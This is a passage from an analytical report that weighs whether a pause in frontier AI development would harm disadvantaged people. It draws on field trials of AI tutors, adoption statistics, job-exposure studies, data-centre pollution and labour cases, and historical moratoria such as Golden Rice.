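The participants were poor by rich countries' standards, but the poorest people could rarely take part. The Nigerian researchers chose schools with computer labs, and only about half of the eligible pupils volunteered. The Kenyan owners had smartphones and used Facebook, and Penda's clinics are private and urban. A rural school with no electricity would need solar panels and devices before it could get the same results, and its pupils might need more help with reading.

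These results show little about disabled people. De Simone and colleagues compare pupils by sex, wealth and earlier marks but not by disability, and the Penda trial excluded patients whose impaired mental capacity prevented them from giving consent. An average can also hide how a small group fared. If 2% of pupils could not use a tutor and everyone else gained 0.31 standard deviations, the average gain would still be 0.30.

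Trials with disabled users also need a different comparison. A trial of AI that describes pictures to blind people, for example, should compare it with the screen reader or human helper they already have. It should count mistakes as well as time saved, because a confident error about the dose on a medicine bottle is worse than no answer. A tool that works well for blind people might do nothing for deaf people, so a single result for "disabled users" would not be very informative.

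### Old models against new ones

All of these studies compared people who had an AI tool with people who had none, or who had a human tutor or a business training guide instead. None randomly assigned people to an older or newer model, so they cannot show how much disadvantaged people would lose if a pause delayed the next model.

We can't fill this gap by comparing one trial with another, because the subjects, tests, pupils and hours all differed. The gain was 0.36 standard deviations in Ghana with a system from early 2024 or before, 0.31 in Nigeria with GPT-4, and 0.26 in Sierra Leone with Gemini models from 2025, but these figures don't show that AI tutors are getting worse. The Sierra Leonean classes switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks, but all at the same time, so we can't separate the effect of the new model from that of six weeks' practice.

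A better trial would randomly assign pupils to no AI, last year's model or this year's. Suppose the older model raised scores by 0.25 standard deviations and the newer one by 0.30. Having no access would then set pupils back five times as much as a one-year pause would set back pupils who already have AI. The trial would have to be large, because detecting the 0.05 difference between the models takes about 25 times as many pupils as detecting the 0.25 gain from the older one.

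Until a trial directly tests whether a pause would harm disadvantaged people, the existing trials offer only hints. In the Penda clinics, officers often ignored good advice, and in Sierra Leone some pupils struggled to read. A pause would not have made either problem worse, and a newer model alone would probably not have solved them. For the Kenyan businesses, however, a more capable model might help by looking at a shop's accounts before answering and warning the owner against a price cut she couldn't afford. If so, the people whom GPT-4 harmed could gain the most from a better model.

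## Who gets new AI first, and what a pause would delay

How much disadvantaged people would lose from a pause depends partly on how long new AI already takes to reach them. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on who uses AI. People in rich countries use it much more, but the figures conflict on whether poor countries are catching up.

### Rich countries and poor ones

Microsoft (2026) estimates what share of people used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period, and compares the Global North (mostly rich countries) with the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) continues the series to March 2026, and Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* gives the figures for April to June 2026.

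| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South keeps growing in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed, because use has risen by about a quarter in both regions. In the latest quarter, use in the South rose by 0.8 percentage points. At that rate, the South would take almost four years to reach the North's present level.

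Some countries don't fit the pattern. In Costa Rica, 29.7% of working-age people use AI, slightly more than the average for the North. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, ranked only 21st in the world in early 2026, with 31.3%. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that use also varies between American states and counties.

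According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania are catching up with early adopters, and Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in a ranking of countries by messages per person. But a country can rise in this ranking even as the gap in messages per person between it and the leading countries widens.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in the least developed countries. The gap between rich and poor countries can still widen when this happens. If use rises from 1% to 4% in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, it quadruples in the poor country and doubles in the rich one, but the gap grows from 19 to 36 percentage points.

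This explains only part of the disagreement, because by Microsoft's count AI use has not grown faster in the South over the past year, even in relative terms. The companies also count different people. OpenAI's figures cover only accounts that individuals manage themselves, so they leave out people who use ChatGPT through an employer or university, who are probably a larger group in rich countries. They also leave out everyone in countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate.

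Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. The estimates are therefore probably least certain for people who own only a phone. They also miss some newer AI services. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft will include more of these services in its next report and expects this to raise China's figure in particular. If Microsoft counts China in the South, the gap will then narrow.

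Anthropic's figures show a much larger gap. The company divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* gives June 2026 scores of 6.40 for Australia, 0.96 for Brazil and 0.14 for Haiti. The average working-age Australian therefore uses Claude about 46 times as much as the average working-age Haitian. India has the second-largest share of Claude use after the United States, at 5.8% in Anthropic's brief on the country, but nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people live there.

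Anthropic's ratio of 46 and Microsoft's ratio of 1.8 can both be right because they measure different things. Microsoft counts someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months the same as someone who works with AI all day, while Anthropic measures how much people use it. Anthropic's comparison also uses Haiti, which is much poorer than most of the Global South. The World Bank found a gap close to Anthropic's, with visits to ChatGPT differing nearly fifty-fold between high-income and low-income countries.

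### Women, older people and the less educated

Women have caught up with men among OpenAI's users worldwide, but not in every country. OpenAI, which guesses users' sex from their first names, reports that 37% of the users it could classify had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did in July 2025. Women have stayed in the majority since. But most users are still men in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali, and women in these countries may well have the longest wait for new AI.

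People aged 35 and over are sending a growing share of ChatGPT messages in almost every country. In France and Czechia their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. This is weak evidence that old people are using ChatGPT more, though, because the age group also includes people in their thirties and forties.

Education probably matters a lot too. Fan and Nguyen find that a small group of professionals generates nearly all the value from AI in developing economies, which suggests that a country's average can rise without much change for a farmer who left school at twelve.

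### Why people wait

JC's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual* (2026), a Brazilian article on Microsoft's research, says that unreliable electricity, a shortage of fast internet connections and too little training in digital skills hold back AI use in poorer countries, not a lack of interest. A more capable model wouldn't remove any of these obstacles and might even need a faster connection.

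Better models have, however, helped with language. JC reports that AI's accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 50% with earlier models to over 90% with recent ones, and that twelve of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest are in Asia. The article attributes this growth mainly to better support for local languages and to models that can handle images and sound as well as text. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese speakers have grown the most.

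A training pause could lengthen the wait for people whose languages AI still handles badly. The added delay would depend on the rule. If developers could keep training models up to today's level, they could add more text in Burmese, for example, without making a model more capable overall. A ban on all large training runs would make this harder.

Local companies can adapt open-weight models and compete on price, which gives poor users options that ChatGPT's free version and cheap subscription don't. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at about a thirtieth of the cost. At that ratio, a tutoring service spending $3,000 a month on o1 could have switched to R1 and spent $100. The cost difference varies by model, and this comparison is nearly two years old.

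### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government or hospital that refused to use Chinese models would be about three months further back.

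Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and a later Epoch comparison found six to seven months in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for a user with an unusual problem.

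The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. American restrictions have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and American companies are trying to stop them from training on American models' answers.

Even ten months is short compared with the four years by which the South's use of AI lags the North's, so most of the delay for poor people must come after a good model is free to download. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At half a byte each, they would take up 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Smaller models need less, and Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. But a clinic would still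 have to buy the card and keep it powered.

### What a two-year pause does to the wait

Suppose a capability first exists in year F and reaches a group after an access lag of L years, in year F + L. If a pause of D years delays the capability by D years, the group gets it in year F + D + L.

Suppose a pause runs from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029, so D is 2. Suppose also that well-off users get new AI after half a year and poor users after five years, roughly in line with Microsoft's figures. The table shows when each group would get a tool that existed at the start of 2026 and one that companies would have built by the start of 2028 without the pause.

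| | Well-off users | Poor users |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 tool, with or without the pause | Mid-2026 | Start of 2031 |
| 2028 tool, no pause | Mid-2028 | Start of 2033 |
| 2028 tool, two-year pause | Mid-2030 | Start of 2035 |
| 2028 tool, pause, and poor users' lag cut by 1.5 years | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |

The pause delays the newer tool by two years for both groups but doesn't delay the older one. Poor users still get the newer tool four and a half years after the well-off, the same gap as without a pause. If governments used the pause to cut that gap by a year and a half, poor users would get the newer tool only half a year later than without a pause.

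A long access lag alone is therefore not evidence that a pause would hurt poor people more. It would hurt them more only if each year of delay harmed them more than it harmed other people, or if the pause made their lag longer.

The first condition may often hold. Suppose the new tool would prevent a disease that kills four in every 1,000 poor people a year and one in every 1,000 well-off people. A two-year delay for both groups would then mean eight more deaths per 1,000 poor people and two more per 1,000 well-off people. But without the delay, the tool would have reached poor people only by 2033, so their additional deaths would come in 2033 and 2034. If cheaper treatments had halved their death rate from the disease by then, the delay would mean four more deaths per 1,000 poor people.

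The second condition depends on the kind of pause. A halt to data-centre building could raise prices and lengthen poor users' lag from five years to six, so they would get the tool three years late instead of two. A pause in training would free computing power and might shorten the lag. But a training pause could still do some harm if its rules discouraged work on small, cheap models, because many existing capabilities will reach poor people only when they can run on an ordinary phone.

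A pause would temporarily narrow the gap between the AI that well-off and poor users have. Before the pause, poor users are four and a half years of progress behind. From mid-2027 the well-off get nothing new for two years, while poor users keep receiving tools built before the pause. By mid-2029, the gap is down to two and a half years of progress. It stays there until the start of 2032, when poor users begin their own two years without new tools, and it is back at four and a half by 2034. Companies that kept improving their internal models would be an exception, since they would never go through a period without better AI.

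### When the lag has nothing to do with AI

The formula assumes that the wait starts when the capability appears. This is reasonable when the wait is for work on the tool itself, such as translating it or testing it in local clinics. But a village without electricity has to wait for a grid connection, which a training pause wouldn't necessarily delay.

Suppose it takes a year to adapt the 2028 tool for the village. Without a pause it is ready in 2029, and with a pause in 2031. The delay then depends on when the electricity arrives:

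- If it arrives by 2029, the village loses the full two years.
- If it arrives in 2030, the village loses one year.
- If it arrives in 2031 or later, the village loses nothing.

The people furthest from AI today could lose least from a short pause, even if they need AI most. Poor people who already have a phone and an internet connection have the most to lose. A student in Nairobi who uses a free chatbot may get a new model on the same day as a student in London, so a two-year pause would delay her access by the full two years, and she may have no other tutor. An average lag of five years for "the poor" obscures the difference between her and a villager without access.

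This also affects the choice of remedy. Bringing electricity to the village a few years early would help its people whether or not frontier AI development continued, but it would not compensate the student in Nairobi for having to wait for a better model.

### Why medicine is slower

New medicines reach patients long after their discovery. Researchers test a promising compound in the laboratory and in animals, then in progressively larger groups of people. If regulators approve it, companies still have to manufacture it, health systems have to buy it, and clinics need staff who know how to use it.

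Suppose AI would have found a drug in 2028, and testing and approval then take nine years. Well-off patients get it in 2037, and poor patients get it five years later, in 2042. If a pause delays the discovery to 2030, the dates become 2039 and 2044. Both groups get the drug two years later, and the length of the later stages doesn't reduce that delay.

The delay shrinks only if drugs have to queue for testing. Suppose researchers have 600 promising drugs and can test 100 a year. After two years without new discoveries, 400 would still be waiting, so testing would have continued at full capacity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument that trials hold medicine back more than discovery does is most persuasive here. Even so, a pause could do harm, because a more capable model might have found a drug so much better than the 600 that it would have been tested first.

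If a disease has no good candidate treatments waiting to be tested, delaying discovery also delays treatment. Barnett mostly has such cases in mind when he writes about reversing ageing.

The long wait also changes who would be harmed by a pause. A woman who has three years to live in 2028 would die before the drug arrived in 2037, so delaying it to 2039 would harm her only if she could otherwise have joined a trial. A pause would mostly harm people who would need the drug in the late 2030s, or in the 2040s in poor countries. Many of them are healthy now, and some are not yet born. This weakens the claim that a pause would take medicine from people who are dying today, though it doesn't make the later patients' loss less serious.

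New uses for old drugs are an important exception. In June 2020, British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths by about a third among Covid patients on ventilators. Hospitals in many countries already had the drug and could start using it almost at once. If better AI found more treatments like this, even poor patients could benefit within months, so a pause would harm them almost as soon as it began. But existing models can also search the medical literature for such treatments, and researchers could keep using those models during a pause.

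For poor patients, the years between approval and delivery are often the easiest to shorten, and if delivery is as slow as Amodei guesses, there is plenty of time to save. In the example, cutting that stage from five years to three would bring the drug to them in 2042 despite the pause, the same year as with no pause and five-year delivery. The same cut without a pause would bring it in 2040.

### Which gains need better models?

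Free models now score well above the ones researchers tested in African schools and clinics. On Epoch's capability index, the first version of GPT-4 scores 126 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. Kimi K2.6, free to download since April 2026, scores 152, and the best closed model at the time scored 159. A school that replaced the first GPT-4 with Kimi K2.6 would gain 26 points, and switching to the best closed model would add another seven.

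The index doesn't measure how well a model teaches, so a gain of 26 points might not improve pupils' marks by much. But the gain does show that poor users would still have a lot of progress to come during a pause. With a five-year lag, improvements that already exist would keep reaching them until the early 2030s.

Existing models can already do much of what people in poorer countries use AI for, including homework help such as explaining school algebra. Blu Radio reports, from Microsoft's analysis of conversations with its Copilot chatbot, that homework's share of AI use is about a third higher in the Global South than in the world as a whole, and the share for learning new skills is 29% higher. People in the Global North use AI more for shopping research and advice.

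Better models matter more for work that people can't yet hand over to AI. A shopkeeper might want an AI agent that keeps her accounts, orders stock and flags supplier overcharges. If current agents make too many mistakes to do this unsupervised, she would have to wait for a better one. A large company has less need to wait, because it can pay staff to check the agent's work.

Scientific discovery would also slow down but not stop, because researchers are still learning what existing models can do. Suppose two years of better models would lead to ten useful new drugs, and today's models could find six of them in the same time. A two-year pause would then delay the other four. Those four would probably be the hardest to find and the most valuable, so counting drugs may understate the loss.

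Reliability gives poor people another reason to want better models. Suppose an AI medical adviser now gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and next year's model would do so in one in 2,000. Among people who use it alone, the new model would prevent 500 dangerous mistakes in every million conversations. Where a nurse reads the advice first and catches nine mistakes in ten, it would prevent only 50. So even if a pause delayed the model by a year for everyone, it could hurt disadvantaged people more, because those without a nurse would face ten times as many extra mistakes per conversation. But giving them a nurse would prevent 900 of the 1,000 mistakes the current model makes in every million conversations.

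## Who is harmed as AI advances

Supporters of a slowdown often say the harms of AI reach disadvantaged people first. The evidence is fairly good for pollution, data work and wrongful decisions about benefits. It is weaker for jobs, because generative AI mostly does office work, and office workers tend to earn more than average. Fraud and cyberattacks affect both rich and poor people, though poor people may take longer to recover.

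### Young workers

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month using records from the payroll company ADP. Employment at the firms in the study rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

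Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, a gap that was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew in those where people use it to help them work.

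AI may not be the cause of the employment gap for young workers. Two findings support AI as the cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), also reports that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

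By contrast, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark up to 2024. Both results can be right, since a fall in hiring of young Americans needn't show up in the average pay of Danes who already have jobs.

It is also unclear how disadvantaged these young Americans are. A graduate who can't find a programming job has suffered a loss, but may have better prospects than a cleaner of the same age whose job AI can't do.

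Another worry is that workers as a whole are getting a smaller share of income and owners a larger one. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share was already falling before chatbots existed, and it can fall even when workers earn more. If pay rises from $50 to $52 and profits rise from $50 to $60, workers are better off, but their share drops from 50% to 46%. In that case, people who own no stock would still fall further behind those who do.

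### Women, clerks and poor countries

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, scores nearly 30,000 work tasks by how well generative AI could do them. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses this index to estimate that about 32% of workers in high-income countries have jobs with some exposure to AI, compared with 15% in low-income countries. An ILO release posted on eTrade for all gives figures of 41% and 11%.

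AI would help with many of these jobs rather than replace them. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) finds that 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries.

Within countries, better-off workers are also more exposed to AI. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. Gmyrek and colleagues think job losses could narrow some income gaps by reducing above-average incomes. But they also expect AI to make richer people's jobs more productive, which would widen other gaps.

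Women's jobs are more at risk than men's, largely because more women do clerical work. In high-income countries, about 17% of women and 11% of men have jobs at risk of automation. The ILO also finds that about 29% of occupations where most workers are women are exposed to AI, compared with 16% of those where most are men. At the highest levels of risk, the shares are 16% and 3%. Secretaries may earn far less than the managers they work for, so an average for "office workers" can hide considerable disadvantage.

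In poor countries, AI's harms could arrive before its benefits. In low-income countries, 13.2% of graduates have jobs that AI might automate, and 72% of those graduates already have internet access. Many people whom AI could help lack it. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with only 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. A bank in Bissau could therefore replace a clerk with AI long before a shop assistant there could use it to manage stock.

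Gmyrek and colleagues warn that the index probably exaggerates AI's effects in poorer countries, because people with the same job title do less analytical work there. An accountant in a poorer country, for example, may spend much of the day handling paper rather than interpreting figures on a screen.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that AI has already reduced demand for some workers. It describes a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies, which found that in high-income countries ChatGPT's release substantially reduced demand for work that AI could replace, while the effect elsewhere was much smaller and statistically insignificant. In South Asia, however, monthly listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace. Online advertisements miss most informal work, so neither result shows much about how AI affects farmers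 or street traders.

Losing a small number of office jobs can hurt a poor country badly. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology contributed 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. If those industries stopped hiring, graduates would suffer first, and the relatives they support might suffer too.

### Premature automation

In *Developing economies should not rush AI automation*, Doumba (2026), Gabon's minister for the digital economy, warns of "premature automation", in which countries adopt AI before they have the digital systems, institutions and alternative jobs needed to gain from it. He writes that about 12 million young Africans enter the labour market each year and only three million find formal work. Automating customer support or public administration could remove some of those formal jobs before others appear.

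The name comes from "premature deindustrialisation", a term the economist Dani Rodrik used for the loss of factory jobs in countries that had not yet become rich. South Korea and Taiwan moved millions of people from farms into factories, where even workers with little schooling could become more productive. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* describes how later countries have run out of these opportunities sooner and at much lower incomes. Selling services online looked like another way to grow. The Philippines' digital service exports grew from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025).

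AI could now close that route too. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says it threatens call-centre work and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services (*AI may not take away many jobs in countries like India*, The Indian Express). In April 2026 the American software company Oracle announced that it had cut 11,000 to 12,000 jobs in India, almost half its workforce there, in a global restructuring.

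Some of these losses may come from spending on AI rather than from AI doing the work. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, says money for new employees is going to AI and data-centre costs instead, partly because servers and memory have become much more expensive. If he is right, a slower data-centre build-out could help Indian graduates even if AI models kept improving.

Venkatesan (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that AI could give a farmer or street vendor a middle-class income without a move to a factory or a large firm, so poor countries needn't follow the East Asian path. Such a change would help far more people than call centres employ. But the trial in Kenya, in which an AI adviser made weaker businesses do worse, is a reason for doubt. A farmer also still needs a road to market and buyers who can afford the extra crops.

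Doumba recommends digitising records first and automating decisions later. He thinks latecomers can do well this way, and points to Pix, a payment system backed by Brazil's government. A government can follow this advice in its own offices whatever happens at the frontier, but it can't stop an American bank from replacing the workers at a call centre in Manila with AI. The pace of AI in rich countries matters more to those workers than their own government's caution.

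### Turbines and electricity bills

The best-documented local harm comes from the gas turbines that xAI runs near Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 over a plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's claim that the company installed turbines there without air permits between August and December 2025. By April there were at least 27, with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

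The NAACP says the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'* adds estimates of 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. According to the complaint, most people in the affected communities are Black.

xAI denies wrongdoing. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no permits, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. xAI also argues that switching the turbines off would force it to shut down computing that the US government and millions of other people use.

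At the end of October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", regardless of what the regulator had said. The same court had already refused a Justice Department request to end the case. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the lawsuit.

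The judge has not decided how much harm the turbines do. The emissions figures describe what the turbines could release, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of traffic and other industry. Meanwhile, residents have had to depend on a regulator that asked for no permits and on a charity willing to sue.

Higher power bills affect many more people. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, estimated that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the cost of securing one year's power supply. That is about $140 a person, though businesses pay part of it. As with more expensive AI subscriptions, the same increase takes a larger share of a poor household's income.

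Data centres don't always raise electricity bills. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that growing demand had tended to lower average prices in American states, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. Prices are more likely to rise where demand grows faster than companies can build power stations and lines.

### The people who label the data

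AI companies hire people to write examples, rate answers and mark harmful material, often through contractors in poorer countries. TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers for Sama, an OpenAI contractor, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. They labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT, and some said the work had left them distressed. Later that year, The Washington Post reported that Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, often delayed or withheld payments to workers in the Philippines.

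Most of this evidence comes from journalists and court cases rather than surveys, so it is hard to tell how typical such treatment is. Still, this harm clearly falls on people with few other options, since a Kenyan with a better offer would be unlikely to take a job reading about torture for $2 an hour.

Data workers could also lose from a pause. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in early 2022, eight months sooner than planned. The workers no longer had to read disturbing texts, but according to TIME most moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. Better pay and counselling would help data workers more than a pause would, and AI companies could afford it. Raising the pay of 100,000 full-time workers by $2 an hour would cost about $400 million a year, much less than these companies spend on data centres.

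### Fraud, wrongful decisions and cyberattacks

Criminals use AI to write convincing messages, clone voices and fake video calls. People over 60 lost nearly $4.9 billion of the $16.6 billion in online crime losses reported to the FBI for 2024. But most of these frauds needed no AI, and older people often have more savings to steal. Rich organisations fall for AI fraud too. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues.

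Total losses are a bad guide to who suffers most. Arup survived losing $25 million, but a pensioner who loses $5,000 may be unable to pay for heating. The evidence that fraud does more damage to poor victims is stronger than the evidence that criminals reach them first.

Wrongful automated decisions about welfare harm mainly disadvantaged people, because few others claim it. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, spread people's annual income evenly over the year to check whether they had claimed too much. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost the job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months on benefits. The government issued about 470,000 wrongful debts before abandoning the method.

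Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a frontier model might well have noticed the mistake. The main failure was that officials made people prove they owed nothing. Doumba describes similar failures elsewhere, in which automated systems relied on incomplete official registers and refused benefits to people who qualified, or governments introduced algorithms before anyone could appeal the decisions.

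Automated decisions can also help poor people. In Kenya, the mobile-money service M-PESA used AI to assess the credit of people without bank accounts, aiming to reach 18 million of them. The World Bank warns that such systems may repeat old biases or push loans on vulnerable customers, especially if the data leave out women and informal workers. For instance, a system may rate a woman who shares her husband's phone as a worse borrower than she is.

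Cyberattacks are the harm most closely tied to frontier models, because finding and exploiting unknown software faults takes skill that few criminals have. A large bank can repair a fault within hours, while a district hospital may share one technician with several other hospitals. In 2022, attacks on Costa Rica's finance ministry and public health service forced hospitals back to paper records, and patients who could not afford private care had to wait.

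Those attackers didn't need AI, but better AI could let many more people do the same. It could also help the hospital's technician find faults before attackers do. Criminals who want money may prefer victims who can pay a large ransom, so poor countries won't necessarily be the first targets. But they are likely to recover more slowly if hit.

### Which harms would a pause reduce?

The table separates a pause in frontier training from a halt to data-centre building. It assumes that people could keep using existing models.

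| Harm | Main source | Effect of a training pause | Effect of a halt to data-centre building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer entry-level office jobs | Systems in use | Delays losses that need better models | May slow losses by making AI more expensive |
| Premature automation | Systems in use, at home and abroad | Gives governments time, but doesn't stop adoption | Similar, but may also make useful tools more expensive |
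| Pollution from turbines | Infrastructure | Little, if companies use the computers to serve customers | Prevents new sites, but leaves existing turbines running |
| Higher electricity bills | Infrastructure | Little at first; may discourage later building | Reduces pressure on prices |
| Badly paid or distressing data work | Frontier training and filters for systems in use | Reduces some of the work and the pay | Little |
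| AI-assisted fraud | Systems in use | Delays better tools | Little |
| Wrongful automated decisions | Systems in use, often simple ones | None | None |
| More capable cyberattacks | Frontier training | Delays new abilities for attackers and defenders | Little at first |

A training pause would do least to reduce several of the harms that fall most clearly on disadvantaged people, such as pollution in Southaven and wrongful benefits decisions. The strongest case for a pause concerns cyberattacks and loss of control of AI, which threaten almost everyone.

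Whether a pause would protect jobs depends on how quickly employers adopt the models they already have. Suppose a bank employs 100 clerks, and existing models could replace 30 of them. The bank reorganises slowly, so it cuts only ten posts a year. Without a pause, better models that could replace another 30 would arrive in a year. A two-year pause would delay them to the end of the third year, just as the bank finished cutting the first 30 posts, so it would save nobody's job. A five-year pause would give the remaining clerks three years without cuts.

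A call centre in Manila with 100 workers might be different. If its American client could replace the first 30 within a year, even a two-year pause would protect the other 70 from cuts while it lasted.

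## What earlier moratoria did to the poor

No government has yet stopped frontier AI development, so evidence on whom a stop would harm has to come from other technologies. The delay to Golden Rice and the closure of Germany's nuclear power stations are the strongest evidence for opponents of a pause, while the Montreal Protocol and bans on police facial recognition better support the case for one. HIV treatment in Africa differs from these cases because nobody had banned the drugs, yet poor people waited years for them.

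| Case | What stopped | Did it restart? | Who lost | Who gained protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Rice | Planting of a genetically modified rice | Planting began in the Philippines in 2022; a court halted it in 2024 | Children short of vitamin A | Farmers and eaters, if the crop has unknown risks |
| Germany's nuclear exit | Nuclear power stations | No | People breathing pollution from coal | People living near reactors |
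| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that destroy ozone | No, by design | Their makers, and some asthma patients | Everyone, especially fair-skinned people |
| Facial-recognition bans | Police use in some American cities | In several places | Possibly victims of crime | People whom the software misidentifies |
| HIV drugs in Africa | Nothing | Not applicable | Africans with HIV | Companies with patents on the drugs |

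### Golden Rice

Many poor families in Asia eat little but rice, and white rice contains no vitamin A. According to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within twelve months. In the 1990s Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer inserted two genes into rice so that the grain would produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. They donated the technology, and farmers in poor countries may save and replant the seed.

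In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated how many healthy years of life India lost because Golden Rice was delayed. Indians were losing about 2.3 million healthy years annually to vitamin A deficiency, through illness and blindness as well as death. On pessimistic assumptions, Golden Rice would have saved about 204,000 of those years, or 9%. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that planting could have started in 2002 and added up all the later savings, discounted at 3% a year. Starting in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million healthy years, compared with 4.14 million for starting in 2012, which gives their well-known figure of 1.4 million life years lost. Without discounting, the loss would be 2.04 million.

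They also estimated the cost that the Indian government must have assigned to the crop's risks to forgo such large net benefits. Valuing a year of healthy life at $500, they put this at $1.7 billion or more, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. They treat this sum as a measure of the opposition's power. But the calculation rests on the assumption that the rice was ready and that only the government's fears held it back, which their critics dispute.

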